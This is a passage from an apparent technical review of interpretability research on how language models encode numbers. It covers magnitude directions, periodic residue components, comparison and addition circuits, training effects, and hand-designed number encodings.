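Later studies had more success with interventions. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 8B whether one person was born before another, so the model had to recall the numbers itself. Five directions, found with partial least squares, predicted birth years, death years and latitudes with an R² above 0.8. In the first half of the layers, shifting the vector at the second name along the first of these directions changed the answers about birth and death years much more often than a random shift did.

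The difference was small for latitude, but the model got only 56% of those questions right to begin with. The measure is also lenient because it counts any changed answer, whether or not it changed in the direction expected from the shift.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, give the fullest account of a comparison so far. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The number vectors in this model have a curved shape, but the researchers could control the comparison through single straight directions. The position along each direction rises almost steadily with the number, so these directions carry size and not a fast wave. The comparison works in four steps:

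1. The model represents the size of each number along one direction at that number's position.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second. The two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions there, so together they form a plane.
3. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges.
4. MLP neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into one signal for which number is larger.

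Preventing twelve neurons, six in each layer, from responding to a change in the plane made the change much less effective. With three numbers, the model still uses one size direction per number. At the second and third numbers, it also represents whether that number is the largest so far.

The circuit determines which position holds the larger number, not what that number is. If researchers copy the model's internal state from a run on 60 and 40 into a run on 12 and 40, the model answers 12, because the copied state marks the first position as holding the larger number. The model apparently copies the digits of its answer from the prompt, so it needs size only to choose which number to copy.

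This is good evidence that comparison can rely on size alone, but it has two limits. Hindupur and colleagues show that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, but not that the model depends on them. They also used only pairs that differ by at least 10 and have different tens digits, which excludes pairs such as 52 and 57, where the last digit matters. A direction that encoded only the tens digit could therefore pass this test.

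Cacioli also found that a size direction weakly affects comparison. At layer 5, moving along it changed the answer's probability by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a random direction.

### Numbers that are close together

Comparing close numbers tests whether a size code is precise enough by itself. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, the sizes a linear probe read from the vectors were too noisy to rank them better than chance. A separate probe that read the result of the comparison directly was right for 93% to 99% of all pairs. The models therefore seem to compute comparisons more accurately than the readable sizes would allow.

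The models' stated answers were much worse, at 50% to 70%. But when both numbers were in the same notation, the models were right every time. Ordinary notation lets a model compare digit by digit, which would explain why it can rank 570 and 580 even with a noisy size code. This also fits Levy and Geva's finding that Llama 3 8B usually ranks numbers correctly even when only the units digit differs. Models may therefore compare distant numbers by size and close ones by digits, although nobody has traced both routes in one model.

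When two quantities have different units, comparing the numbers alone can give the wrong answer, since 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found that accuracy falls sharply when two such quantities are close. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer, while two coarse cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Errors in these cases come mostly from conflicts between the cues, so a more precise number code would not necessarily reduce them.

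### Estimates and judgments of similarity

Psychologists distinguish two number systems in people, an evolutionarily old one that estimates quantities and a learned, symbolic one that calculates exactly (*The Representational Geometry of Number*, 2026). A typical sign of the estimating system is that people take longer to compare two numbers that are close together.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model given 8,192 examples of each task. When one three-digit number was half the other, the model picked the larger one 97% of the time, but when they differed by a fifteenth, it was right only 68% of the time. Its accuracy at judging whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third fell in the same way, from 93% to 62%. The sum and the third number had the same number of digits, so the model could not use length to find the answer. The same model did learn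 to count upward exactly, including when a digit had to be carried.

This is one of the few results that cover both rough and exact tasks in a single model. The study measured only the model's answers, so it cannot show that the two kinds of task use different components. Counting is also a very limited form of exact arithmetic, because most digits stay the same from one number to the next.

Language models' judgments of how close two numbers are depend on the digits as well as on size. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the difference in log size and with edit distance, the number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. On average, log size alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone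 explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%.

The mix depends on context. When the prompt labeled the numbers as integers with int(), log size alone explained 65% and edit distance 16%. When it labeled them as text with str(), the figures were 41% and 31%. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes could also recover both kinds of distance from the vector at the end of the prompt, though they did not fully separate them.

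The digit-based similarity can cause mistakes. In one test, models needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and had to choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. GPT-4o chose wrongly in 0.02% of such three-digit cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.86%. With five-digit numbers, Llama's error rate rose to 47.03%.

Marjieh and colleagues attribute these errors to models treating numbers as strings, but periodic components could also explain them. In the three-digit cases, the wrong option was always exactly 100 below the target, so the two numbers share a position on every circle of the helix. A model that gave the circles too much weight would make the same mistakes as one that compared strings. The regression on similarity ratings cannot distinguish the two explanations either, because it had no separate term for shared remainders. If the circles are responsible, residues make models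 less accurate on this task.

### Changing one component and testing both kinds of task

The claim that estimation relies on size, and exact arithmetic on both size and residues, is inferred from studies of different models. The most direct test would remove the magnitude component from one model, measure both estimation and exact arithmetic, and then do the same with the periodic components. No published study appears to have done this.

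The filtering experiments by Zhou and colleagues on the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL come closest. They measured only exact addition, but the model's errors were all multiples of 10 without the MLPs' low frequencies and all smaller than 6 without attention's high ones. This also shows how often its answers were approximately right:

| Frequencies removed | Exactly right | Within 5 of the right answer | Right last digit |
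|---|---|---|---|
| Low, from MLPs | 35.9% | 35.9% | 100% |
| High, from attention | 78.4% | 100% | 78.4% |

If the task had been to get within 5 of the sum, the model would not have needed attention's high frequencies for any test problem. The separation is clear, but it comes from a single model trained to give exact sums. A model asked which of two numbers is larger may use an entirely different circuit, as Qwen's comparison neurons suggest.

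*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that a few Fourier components were both necessary and sufficient for addition in small models trained on modular arithmetic. One set-up combined addition with finding the larger of two numbers, but the study tested the Fourier components only on addition. Removing them in that set-up and measuring comparison as well would have shown directly whether comparison depends on them.

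Experiments on digits separate size from residue in a different way. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the activity of the hundreds-digit neurons in Llama 3 8B, the answer often changed by hundreds but kept its remainder after division by 100. This result again concerns only exact answers, and a hundreds digit is much more specific than a general representation of size.

Exact arithmetic does not always depend visibly on periodic components. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition and subtraction in Gemma4-12B-it, with problems given as text or images. In each condition, they found 22 directions that let them swap one answer for another, with a success rate of 69% to 86%. The 11 directions that best matched Fourier waves accounted for only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

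Part of the difference may come from where Juan and colleagues measured. They looked at layer 43 of 48, just before Gemma writes the first digit of the answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so at that point it is about to write the 5 of 52, which depends on the rough size of the result. Earlier layers could still use circles.

The last digit was nevertheless already present. Nine of the 22 directions help choose the digit the model is about to write, and the other 13 have little effect on it. For two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping one answer for the other in those 13 directions kept the 5 and changed the next digit to the intended one 77.6% of the time. A model needs the last digit to give an exact answer, but it does not have to keep that digit on a circle all the way to the output.

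## How training produces the two components

A network can learn to add without developing spikes at short periods. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2-XL on their addition problems from random starting weights, making 500 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the pretrained copy. It got about 190 test problems wrong (94.44% accuracy), while the pretrained copy got 9 wrong (99.74%). The copy trained from random weights had no spikes in its embeddings or in the scores from its layers.

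Every wrong answer was within 2 of the right one, and many were off by 1. The network had therefore learned a precise magnitude code from addition alone. The pretrained copy got only 78.4% right after the high-frequency components were removed from its attention.

The spikes are missing because the network did not favor periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It could still have had fast waves, since a score that peaks sharply at a single number contains waves of every period at similar strength, so no period stands out.

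### Transplanted embeddings

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, on the same problems. It reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from random weights. They then repeated the training with frozen embeddings from the pretrained GPT-2-small, starting all the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs, and the model learned much faster.

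This is strong evidence that pretraining stores something in the embeddings that helps with addition, but weaker evidence that the periodic components are responsible, because the transplant also brings the size component and everything else in the embeddings. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its output, so the transplant also gave the model a ready-made way to score answers. Transplanting the embeddings without their high frequencies, or shuffling them among the numbers, would separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues report neither control, though Hong and colleagues found that a shuffled helix made their small models perform worse.

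### Spikes from number frequencies

To find out what in ordinary text produces the periodic components, Fu and colleagues retrained their 300-million-parameter transformer several times, changing one property of the training each time. In the most drastic version, they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random, according to how often each number occurs in the whole collection. This preserved the frequencies of the numbers but removed all connection between a number and the text around it.

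The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived almost unchanged. A likely reason is that a model must still learn which numbers are common. When the context gives no clue, the best it can do is to give each number n a probability proportional to its frequency p(n). These models use the same matrix for embeddings and output, so the score for n is the product of the final residual vector h and the embedding e(n), which gives

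h · e(n) = log p(n) + constant

The embeddings must then vary along h with the logarithm of each number's frequency. If 50 is four times as common as 47, for example, their positions along h differ by log 4, or 1.39. Because round numbers are more common, positions along this one direction already peak every ten numbers.

Linear probes for the residues did no better than chance on this model, so the spikes can come from number frequencies alone.

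### What makes residues readable

The other changes to the training text left the spikes in place too, but they had very different effects on how well a probe could read the last digit. The table gives Cohen's κ in percent:

| Change to training | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
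| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | chance |

For the swap, Fu and colleagues kept the words in place and replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, in their original order. The model could still learn which numbers tend to follow one another, but not which words go with which numbers. The probe's accuracy on the last digit fell from about 87% to 36%.

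To stop numbers from interacting, they left the text unchanged but let tokens attend only within their own segment, with segment boundaries halfway between numbers. Each segment contains one number, so the model can learn about a number only from the words around it. This model reached a κ of 45.0 on the last digit and 85.9 on parity. Models therefore learn the last digit better from words alone than from sequences of numbers alone, and they do much better with access to both.

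The effects of context and interaction are hard to separate in these experiments. A segment with one number also contains less text, so some of the fall to 45.0 may come from lost context. A short window usually contains fewer numbers, so some of the fall to 40.6 may come from lost interaction between numbers.

Even with a context of two tokens, where each prediction depends on only one earlier token, κ is still 40.6. Fu and colleagues do not identify which words help. One candidate is the ending of ordinals, because "rd" can follow 23 but not 24. Ordinal endings would separate 1, 2 and 3 from the other digits but not 6 from 7, so there must be other cues.

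Residues appeared gradually during training. Both the Fourier power and the probes' accuracy rose smoothly, unlike in the small networks that grokked modular addition.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on 6-digit and 9-digit addition. The one trained on unchanged text learned considerably faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. This comparison can't show that readable residues caused the faster learning, because the random replacement also removed whatever information the text contained about the numbers' size.

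### Architecture and optimizer

With the text held fixed, the type of network and the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights during training) also affect the residues. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, the widely used AdamW and the newer Muon. They also included two older ways of making word vectors, word2vec and PPMI, which learn from how often words occur near each other:

| System | κ for n mod 10, Muon | κ for n mod 10, AdamW |
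|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | chance |
| word2vec | 29.3 (own method) | – |
| PPMI | 27.1 (own method) | – |

Muon does better for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, while AdamW does slightly better for Mamba-2, another newer kind of recurrent network. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, and Muon updated only the weight matrices of the other layers. Muon must therefore affect the embeddings indirectly, through how the rest of the network learns to use them.

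Adding residual connections, so that each layer adds to a running vector as in a transformer, partly fixed the LSTM's failure. It raised κ from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit, whereas cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 changed nothing. Residual connections also made the scatter within each residue class much less lopsided, reducing the ratio between its largest and smallest variance from 8,569 to 1,048, so less of the residue signal was lost in that scatter.

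Fu and colleagues call the spikes universal, but they did not examine OLMo 2 32B, in which Kadlčík and colleagues found little of the usual wave pattern. Nobody has explained this exception, which would be a useful test of the claim that frequencies alone are enough to produce spikes.

### Learning residues from addition

Ordinary text is one source of readable residues. Addition is another, but only when the tokenizer splits the numbers. Suppose a tokenizer uses chunks of three digits and the model must add 347,600 and 251,700. The last chunks are 600 and 700, which add up to 1,300, so the last chunk of the answer is 300 and a 1 carries over. The first chunk is 347 + 251 + 1 = 599. In general, the chunks of the answer are

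c(i) = (a(i) + b(i) + carry) mod 1000

where the carry is 0 or 1. Each output token is therefore the remainder of a sum. If the tokenizer groups digits from the left, as Llama 3's does, the last chunk may have only one or two digits. It is then the sum's remainder after division by 10 or 100, so the argument still works.

When the training examples add three-digit numbers whose sum is at most 999, no sum wraps around. The examples would be the same if the rule were addition modulo 1000 or modulo 1111, and a simple size code would fit them equally well.

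Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on both kinds of addition, with two runs per optimizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits, every run produced sharp spikes, and probes recovered n mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. A probe that places each number on a circle by its last digit was right 84% of the time on numbers it was not trained on.

With single-token numbers, results varied between runs. Muon produced spikes at periods unrelated to 10. One AdamW run learned to solve new problems after a long period of memorization, while the other never did. Residue probes stayed near chance, and the circle probe was right only 11% of the time. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch, learned single-token addition without the usual spikes.

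The two kinds of addition differ in the number of possible problems as well as in tokenization. Single-token addition has only about 500,000 problems, and the models saw each roughly 1,000 times, so they could memorize the answers. Nine-digit addition has far too many problems to memorize.

In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues removed this difference by training models on 6-digit addition with two tokenizers. One splits numbers into three-digit chunks, and the other gives most six-digit numbers their own token. Only the model with the three-digit chunks developed the spikes and readable residues. This is the best evidence that the tokenizer matters, although the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens, so its model sees each one much less often.

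### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

It is less clear why adding modulo 1000 should favor such short periods. Fu and colleagues argue that the task pushes the embeddings toward power at the harmonics of 1000, and therefore also at the harmonics of every divisor of 1000. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. With 1,000 number tokens, every wave the Fourier transform measures is a harmonic of 1000, so power at these harmonics only shows that the number vectors differ from one another. A single circle of period 1,000 would in principle be enough to add chunks, and it has no power at period 10.

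That 1,000-step circle would place neighboring numbers only 0.36 degrees apart, making them hard to distinguish, so the model also needs waves with shorter periods. But any wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps would work, including one with a period of 1000/387, or about 2.58. The small networks trained on addition modulo 113 learned similarly arbitrary periods.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how such waves grow during training by writing the weights as sums of waves and tracking how they change, but it assumes the modulus is a prime greater than 2.

 

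A prime has no smaller factors, so the theory in this 2026 paper cannot show why a model would prefer periods that divide 10.

The best clue comes from changing the number base. Fu and colleagues trained models on 6-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16:

| Base | Residues that probes read perfectly |
|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 15, a digit's remainders after division by 3 and 5 identify it. For example, 7 is the only digit that leaves remainders of 1 and 2. A model can therefore split the addition of two digits into two smaller problems and combine the results. In base 10, the smaller problems are addition mod 2 and mod 5. Base 16 has no such split because its only smaller factors are 2, 4 and 8, and 7 and 15 leave the same remainders after division by each of them.

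The explanation fits all three bases, but it doesn't fully account for the failure in base 16. Parity is still a valid smaller problem there, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the two numbers. Solving it would halve the number of possible digits. Fu and colleagues also don't report the base-16 model's accuracy, so it may not have learned a general method of addition. Base 12 would be a good further test. If the explanation is right, base 12 should yield periods 3 and 4, while base 9 should yield none.

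### Where the magnitude component comes from

Fu and colleagues probed their models only for residues, so their experiments do not show which parts of the text teach a model about size. The best available theory is in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the fact that texts mention 1914 with 1918 more often than with 1818.

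Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i,j) the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Methods such as word2vec choose vectors so that the product of two words' vectors approximates

M(i,j) ≈ log [P(i,j) / (P(i)·P(j))]

M is zero if two words occur together only as often as chance predicts. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words along a scale such as time, M depends only on the distance between them, so it stays the same when both words move one step along the scale. The patterns that keep their shape under such a move are waves, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates of the word vectors are waves too.

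For a scale with two ends, they rescale positions to run from −1 to 1 and let M fall with distance d as exp(−d/σ), where σ sets how quickly it falls. The variance along a wave with wavenumber k (2π divided by its period) is then proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

Slow waves have a small k, so they are the strongest. Applying the formulas to the integers 0 to 999, with σ = 1 as an example, gives these first four components:

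| Component | Period | Share of variance | Fit to a straight line, using components so far (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,549 | 45% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 956 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 639 | 9% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 494 | 6% | 0.99 |

No coordinate changes linearly with the number, but a linear probe could read the number's size almost perfectly from three of them. If this theory applies to integers, a model's embeddings store size as several long waves, which together can approximate a line.

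Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors made from Wikipedia, using months, US states and the years 1700 to 2020. The vectors for years follow the predicted curves well, with kinks around the two world wars, which an unusual number of Wikipedia articles cover. Years in the language model Gemma 2 2B form a similar curve. But Gemma reads one digit at a time, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also have similar vectors.

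The structure does not depend on the words occurring with each other. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" occur more often with some months than with others. Numbers could get their order in the same indirect way, from the units and nouns around them. Researchers could test this by probing for number size in the model whose numbers could not interact.

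Years are the only integers in these tests. Karkada and colleagues say the theory should cover number lines, but they did not test one, and they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" only as examples of words without a season. Years may also be an unusually favorable case, since each refers to a point in time, while 57 can be an age, a price or a page. For ordinary integers, the chance that two numbers occur together might depend more on their ratio than on their difference. The same reasoning would suggest slow waves along a logarithmic scale, which would fit the compressed spacing that several studies found.

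The smooth fall with distance also cannot produce the periodic component. In the example above, a wave of period 10 has about 1/19,000 of the variance of the first component and does not stand out from waves of nearby periods. But if numbers with the same last digit occurred together just 1% more often than the smooth rule predicts, the wave of period 10 would have about 100 times the variance of those nearby waves. Both components could then come from one table of how often numbers occur together. Researchers could check this by counting pairs of numbers in a large collection of text.

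## Why a model benefits from having both

To compute 36+59 exactly from size alone, a model would have to represent the size of the answer to within half a unit. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that language models cannot represent size that precisely, and that they use circles to add because circles tolerate small errors. They compare this to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule, whose accuracy depends on how precisely someone can read a position on its scale.

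### Adding along a line

A preliminary test on GPT-J checked whether numbers can be added using their positions on a line. It used the model's vectors for 0 to 99, taken just after the first layer. A line ℓ, fitted using the first 50 principal components of these vectors, gives each number a position. The fit looks almost perfect, with an R² of 0.997. A sum counted as correct if ℓ(a)+ℓ(b) was closer to the position of a+b than to that of any other number. For answers below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% of such sums right.

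A short calculation shows why such a good linear fit gives such poor sums. The numbers 0 to 99 have a variance of 833. The line leaves 0.3% of this unexplained, or 2.5, so its typical error for one number is √2.5, or about 1.6. If the errors of two numbers are independent, their variances add up to 5, and the typical error of the sum is about 2.2. If the errors are also normally distributed, the estimate is within 0.5 of the right answer only 18% of the time, which is consistent with the test result, but within 5 of it 97% of the time.

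That is close enough for a model that also knows the last digit. Suppose the estimate for 36+59 is 92.3. The nearest whole number is 92, which is wrong, but the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. Knowing any residue leaves fewer candidates, so the estimate can be further off:

| What the model knows besides the estimate | Gap between candidates | Largest harmless error | Chance of the right answer |
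|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Parity | 2 | 1 | 35% |
| Remainder after division by 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 74% |
| Last digit | 10 | 5 | 97% |

To get 99% of sums right, the estimate's typical error can be at most 0.19 if the model has only the estimate, or 1.9 if it also has the last digit. These figures illustrate the argument and are not measurements of GPT-J.

The table assumes that the model always gets the last digit right, but a Fourier spike does not guarantee that. Probes on the 300-million-parameter transformer trained by Fu and colleagues recovered a number's last digit correctly about 87% of the time. If a model read each of two numbers with that accuracy, the last digit of their sum would be right only about three quarters of the time, and the combined answer could be right no more often than that.

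The line test shows that a line through the strongest directions is too imprecise, but it doesn't rule out a precise size code in GPT-J. The model has only 100 vectors for these numbers, so a linear readout that used all 99 of their dimensions, instead of just the first 50, could almost certainly place every number exactly, and adding along that line would never fail. But the vectors hardly differ in the extra dimensions, so such a readout would be very sensitive to anything else in the residual stream.

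A network can learn a much more precise magnitude code, as a copy of GPT-2-XL did when it learned addition from random weights. A model therefore doesn't strictly need periodic components to add, although the pretrained copy made far fewer errors.

Training on ordinary text makes residues readable in a model's number representations, even without any training aimed at addition. A model may therefore learn both the magnitude and periodic components from text and only later start using them, so their usefulness does not explain why models have them.

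### What residues leave open

Residues have the opposite problem, since they can be exact without determining a number's size. A number's remainders for several periods determine only its remainder for their least common multiple. For periods 2, 5 and 10, this multiple is 10, so the three circles together identify only the last digit. For example, 5, 95, 105 and 185 have the same position on all three.

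Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 run from 0 to 198, so about 20 possible sums share each last digit. A model that knew only the last digit and always guessed the most common sum with that digit would be right 9.75% of the time. In this example, a model would be right 18% of the time using size alone, about 10% using the last digit alone, and 97% using both.

Periods with no common factors would distinguish more numbers. The least common multiple of 7, 9 and 10 is 630, so the remainders for these three periods uniquely identify every number from 0 to 629. Probes can read all three remainders quite well from DeepSeek-V3's embeddings, so a large model could in principle do without a size component over this range.

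With a periodic code alone, small misreadings cause large errors. For example, periods 7 and 10 together identify every whole number from 0 to 69, and 31 has remainders 3 and 1. If a model misreads the 3 as a 4, it gets 11, and if it misreads it as a 2, it gets 51. Misreading a position on a number line by one step would change the number by only 1. Even a rough estimate of size would be enough to rule out 11 and 51, so a magnitude code can help catch errors in the remainders, just as the remainders can help catch errors in magnitude.

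### Why a circle of period 100 does not replace the others

The helix in GPT-J includes a circle of period 100, on which every number from 0 to 99 has its own position. Although n mod 100 determines n mod 2, 5 and 10, the circles with shorter periods still help a model tell neighboring numbers apart. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a number embedding designed by hand, explains that neighboring numbers move closer together on the circle as the period grows, until a model can hardly distinguish them. The paper calls this the "necessity of different periods", although only a model with limited precision needs them.

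How much precision matters is easy to work out. Suppose that noise typically moves a point along any circle by a tenth of the radius, which is 5.7 degrees:

| Circle | One step | Typical error | Chance of reading it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 100 | 3.6° | 1.6 numbers | 25% for the exact number |
| Period 10 | 36° | 0.16 numbers | 99.8% for the last digit |

The slow circle here is about as imprecise as the line in GPT-J. But it is within 5 of the right number 99.8% of the time, so the two circles together identify the number more than 99% of the time. A larger slow circle would also help, and GPT-J's slower circles tend to be larger. But a period-100 circle would need almost ten times the radius of a period-10 circle to separate neighboring numbers equally well.

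Zhou and colleagues made a similar argument about GPT-2-XL in 2024. They pointed out that placing the peak of the period-520 wave exactly on the answer amounts to choosing among 520 classes, which is hard to learn, and that waves with shorter periods make this unnecessary. Transplanting sums between prompts in Llama also showed that a period-100 circle cannot separate 14 from 114.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the circles as a kind of error-correcting code. This fits the last digit, which corrects any estimate that is off by less than 5, but the estimate cannot correct the last digit. If a model takes the last digit of 95 to be 4, an estimate of 92 leads it to 94, and the model cannot detect the mistake from the estimate. Only circles that repeat some of the last digit's information could protect it. A period-2 circle, for example, would show that the answer is odd and so cannot end in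 4. In the FoNE paper, Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that language models have periods 2 and 5 alongside 10 for robustness, but they did not test this in a language model.

### Errors that models make on their own

If a model combines a rough size with a separately computed last digit, most of its wrong answers should be off by exactly 10. GPT-J fits this pattern: its wrong answers are 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. If it got the last digit right and chose the other digits at random, only about one wrong answer in ten would be off by 10.

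Forgotten carries do not seem to cause these errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark's chi-squared test can't completely rule out a small effect, but GPT-J gave more than 975 wrong numbers, so a strong link between carrying and errors should have been visible. A forgotten carry also could not explain the answers that are 10 too high. A model that combines a size estimate with a last digit doesn't need to carry, so this account predicts no such link.

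The shares of answers 10 too low and 10 too high are also plausible for such an estimate. If the last digit were always right, a typical error of about 3 and an average error slightly below zero would produce roughly the same shares. The bias toward low answers could come from GPT-J's final scores, which tend to favor smaller numbers. The other 26% of the wrong numbers need a different explanation.

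The older results for Phi-2 and GPT-4o look similar. Most of Phi-2's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, and GPT-4o usually got only one digit wrong in long sums.

Error patterns of this kind cannot show whether a model uses the two components or computes each digit separately, because an answer that is off by 10 often has just one wrong digit, in the tens place. The filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL are better evidence because the researchers removed the low frequencies directly and then saw only errors that were multiples of 10.

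### Encodings designed by hand

Researchers have also built number encodings by hand, choosing what a number's vector contains. The simplest one supplies only size. *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) replaces every number in a text with the same placeholder token and multiplies that token's learned vector by the number's value. A separate output layer produces each number as a single value on a continuous scale.

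A size code works well for smooth quantities. In one test, a model had to infer the size of a planet's orbit from simulated positions. The orbit sizes in the training data were either 1 or above 1.16, and the test used values in between. The mean squared error was 0.00016 with xVal, which uses a size code, and 0.0041 with the best of four text encodings. Three of the four text encodings never predicted a value they had not seen in training. For values like those in the training data, the best text encodings did better, with an error of 0.000004 against 0.000051 for xVal, though xVal's result varied a lot between runs. A size code thus seems good at predicting values between those seen in training, but less good at reproducing known values exactly.

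FoNE takes the opposite approach and uses only circles, with one for each decimal digit. Their periods are powers of ten. The number 4.17, for instance, gets circles of periods 0.1, 1 and 10, which encode the remainders 0.07, 0.17 and 4.17. To read an answer, the model compares two coordinates of its final vector with ten points on a circle, separately for each digit. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from random weights with FoNE, xVal and two ordinary tokenizers:

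| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |
| Several digits per token | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |

The addition problems use numbers with three digits before the decimal point and three after it. An exact answer requires an error below 0.0005 on sums that can reach almost 2,000, and GPT-J's line already failed on a much easier version of this problem. Transformers also rescale their vectors to a standard length between layers, which removes much of the difference between 57 times a vector and 58 times the same vector.

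FoNE encodes size as well as residues, so the table is not a comparison of size against residues. Its slowest circle covers the whole range of numbers, just as a period-100 circle covers 0 to 99. The two methods also produce answers differently, since xVal must output one exact value while FoNE chooses among ten options for each digit. The results show that size alone, in this form, is not enough for exact arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues report no version of FoNE without the slow circles, so we can't tell from these results what happens without size.

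Adding circles based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference, so the extra periods that language models develop are not necessary when a model reads out each digit separately. Using only circles based on 5 reduced accuracy to 1.52% on decimal addition and 1.55% on integer addition, probably because digits that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, share a point in the output. A model that had to guess between two digits at each of six positions would be right one time in 64, or 1.56%. Circles based on 7 also failed, with at most 3.64% accuracy on any task, because a remainder after division by 7 does not determine a decimal digit.

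Zhou and colleagues also tried writing each digit directly into its own coordinate, so that 567 becomes [5, 6, 7], instead of placing it on a circle as FoNE does. This reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE exceeded that accuracy after six. The units coordinate still repeats every ten numbers, so it is also periodic, but with a sawtooth shape. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a separate signal for each digit, and the circular shape mainly makes learning faster and more reliable.

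### Mixed encodings

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) proposes BitTokens, which use the 64 bits computers usually use to store decimal numbers. One bit gives the sign, 11 give an exponent and 52 give the remaining detail. For example, 57 is 1.78125 × 2⁵. The exponent 5 shows that the number is at least 32 and less than 64, and the first five detail bits, 11001, add 16, 8 and 1 to 32. Between consecutive powers of two, each detail bit alternates between 0 and 1 at a fixed interval. BitTokens thus combine a rough logarithmic size with periodic components, although the periods are powers of two and change with the exponent.

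Kreitner and colleagues trained small models with 117 million parameters on ordinary text and six number tasks at once. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to almost 10¹⁵. These are the shares of exactly correct answers:

| Task | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens | One token per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the interval that contains a number | 32.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.2% |
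| Sorting a list | 0% | 57.4% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| Multiplication | 3.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% | 78.4% |

xVal's failure at sorting says little about comparison, because the model had to write out every number in the list exactly. The interval task is fairer, since the answer is a letter. Guessing would be right about 24% of the time, so xVal is only slightly better than chance even on a task that in principle needs nothing but size. The likely cause is that many of the numbers were very close together, while xVal had to squeeze the whole range into a scale from −5 to 5. FoNE solved the same task almost perfectly without a linear size component. Its slow circles and digits are evidently enough to compare numbers.

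BitTokens do best overall, but their combination of size and detail is probably not the main reason. Much of their lead over FoNE is in multiplication, for which circles are poorly suited. Adding two numbers only requires adding their angles on each circle. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no such shortcut, so a network has to convert the circles into digits, multiply these and convert the result back. (For numbers with at most four digits FoNE still multiplies well, as the earlier table shows.)

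Two control experiments also show that the number base and the training schedule account for much of BitTokens' advantage over FoNE. Answers were scored by the share of significant digits that were right before the first mistake. For multiplication, this score fell from 0.99 to 0.53 when BitTokens used base 10 instead of base 2. It fell to 0.39 when training no longer presented easy problems before hard ones, not far above FoNE's 0.29 under the same conditions.

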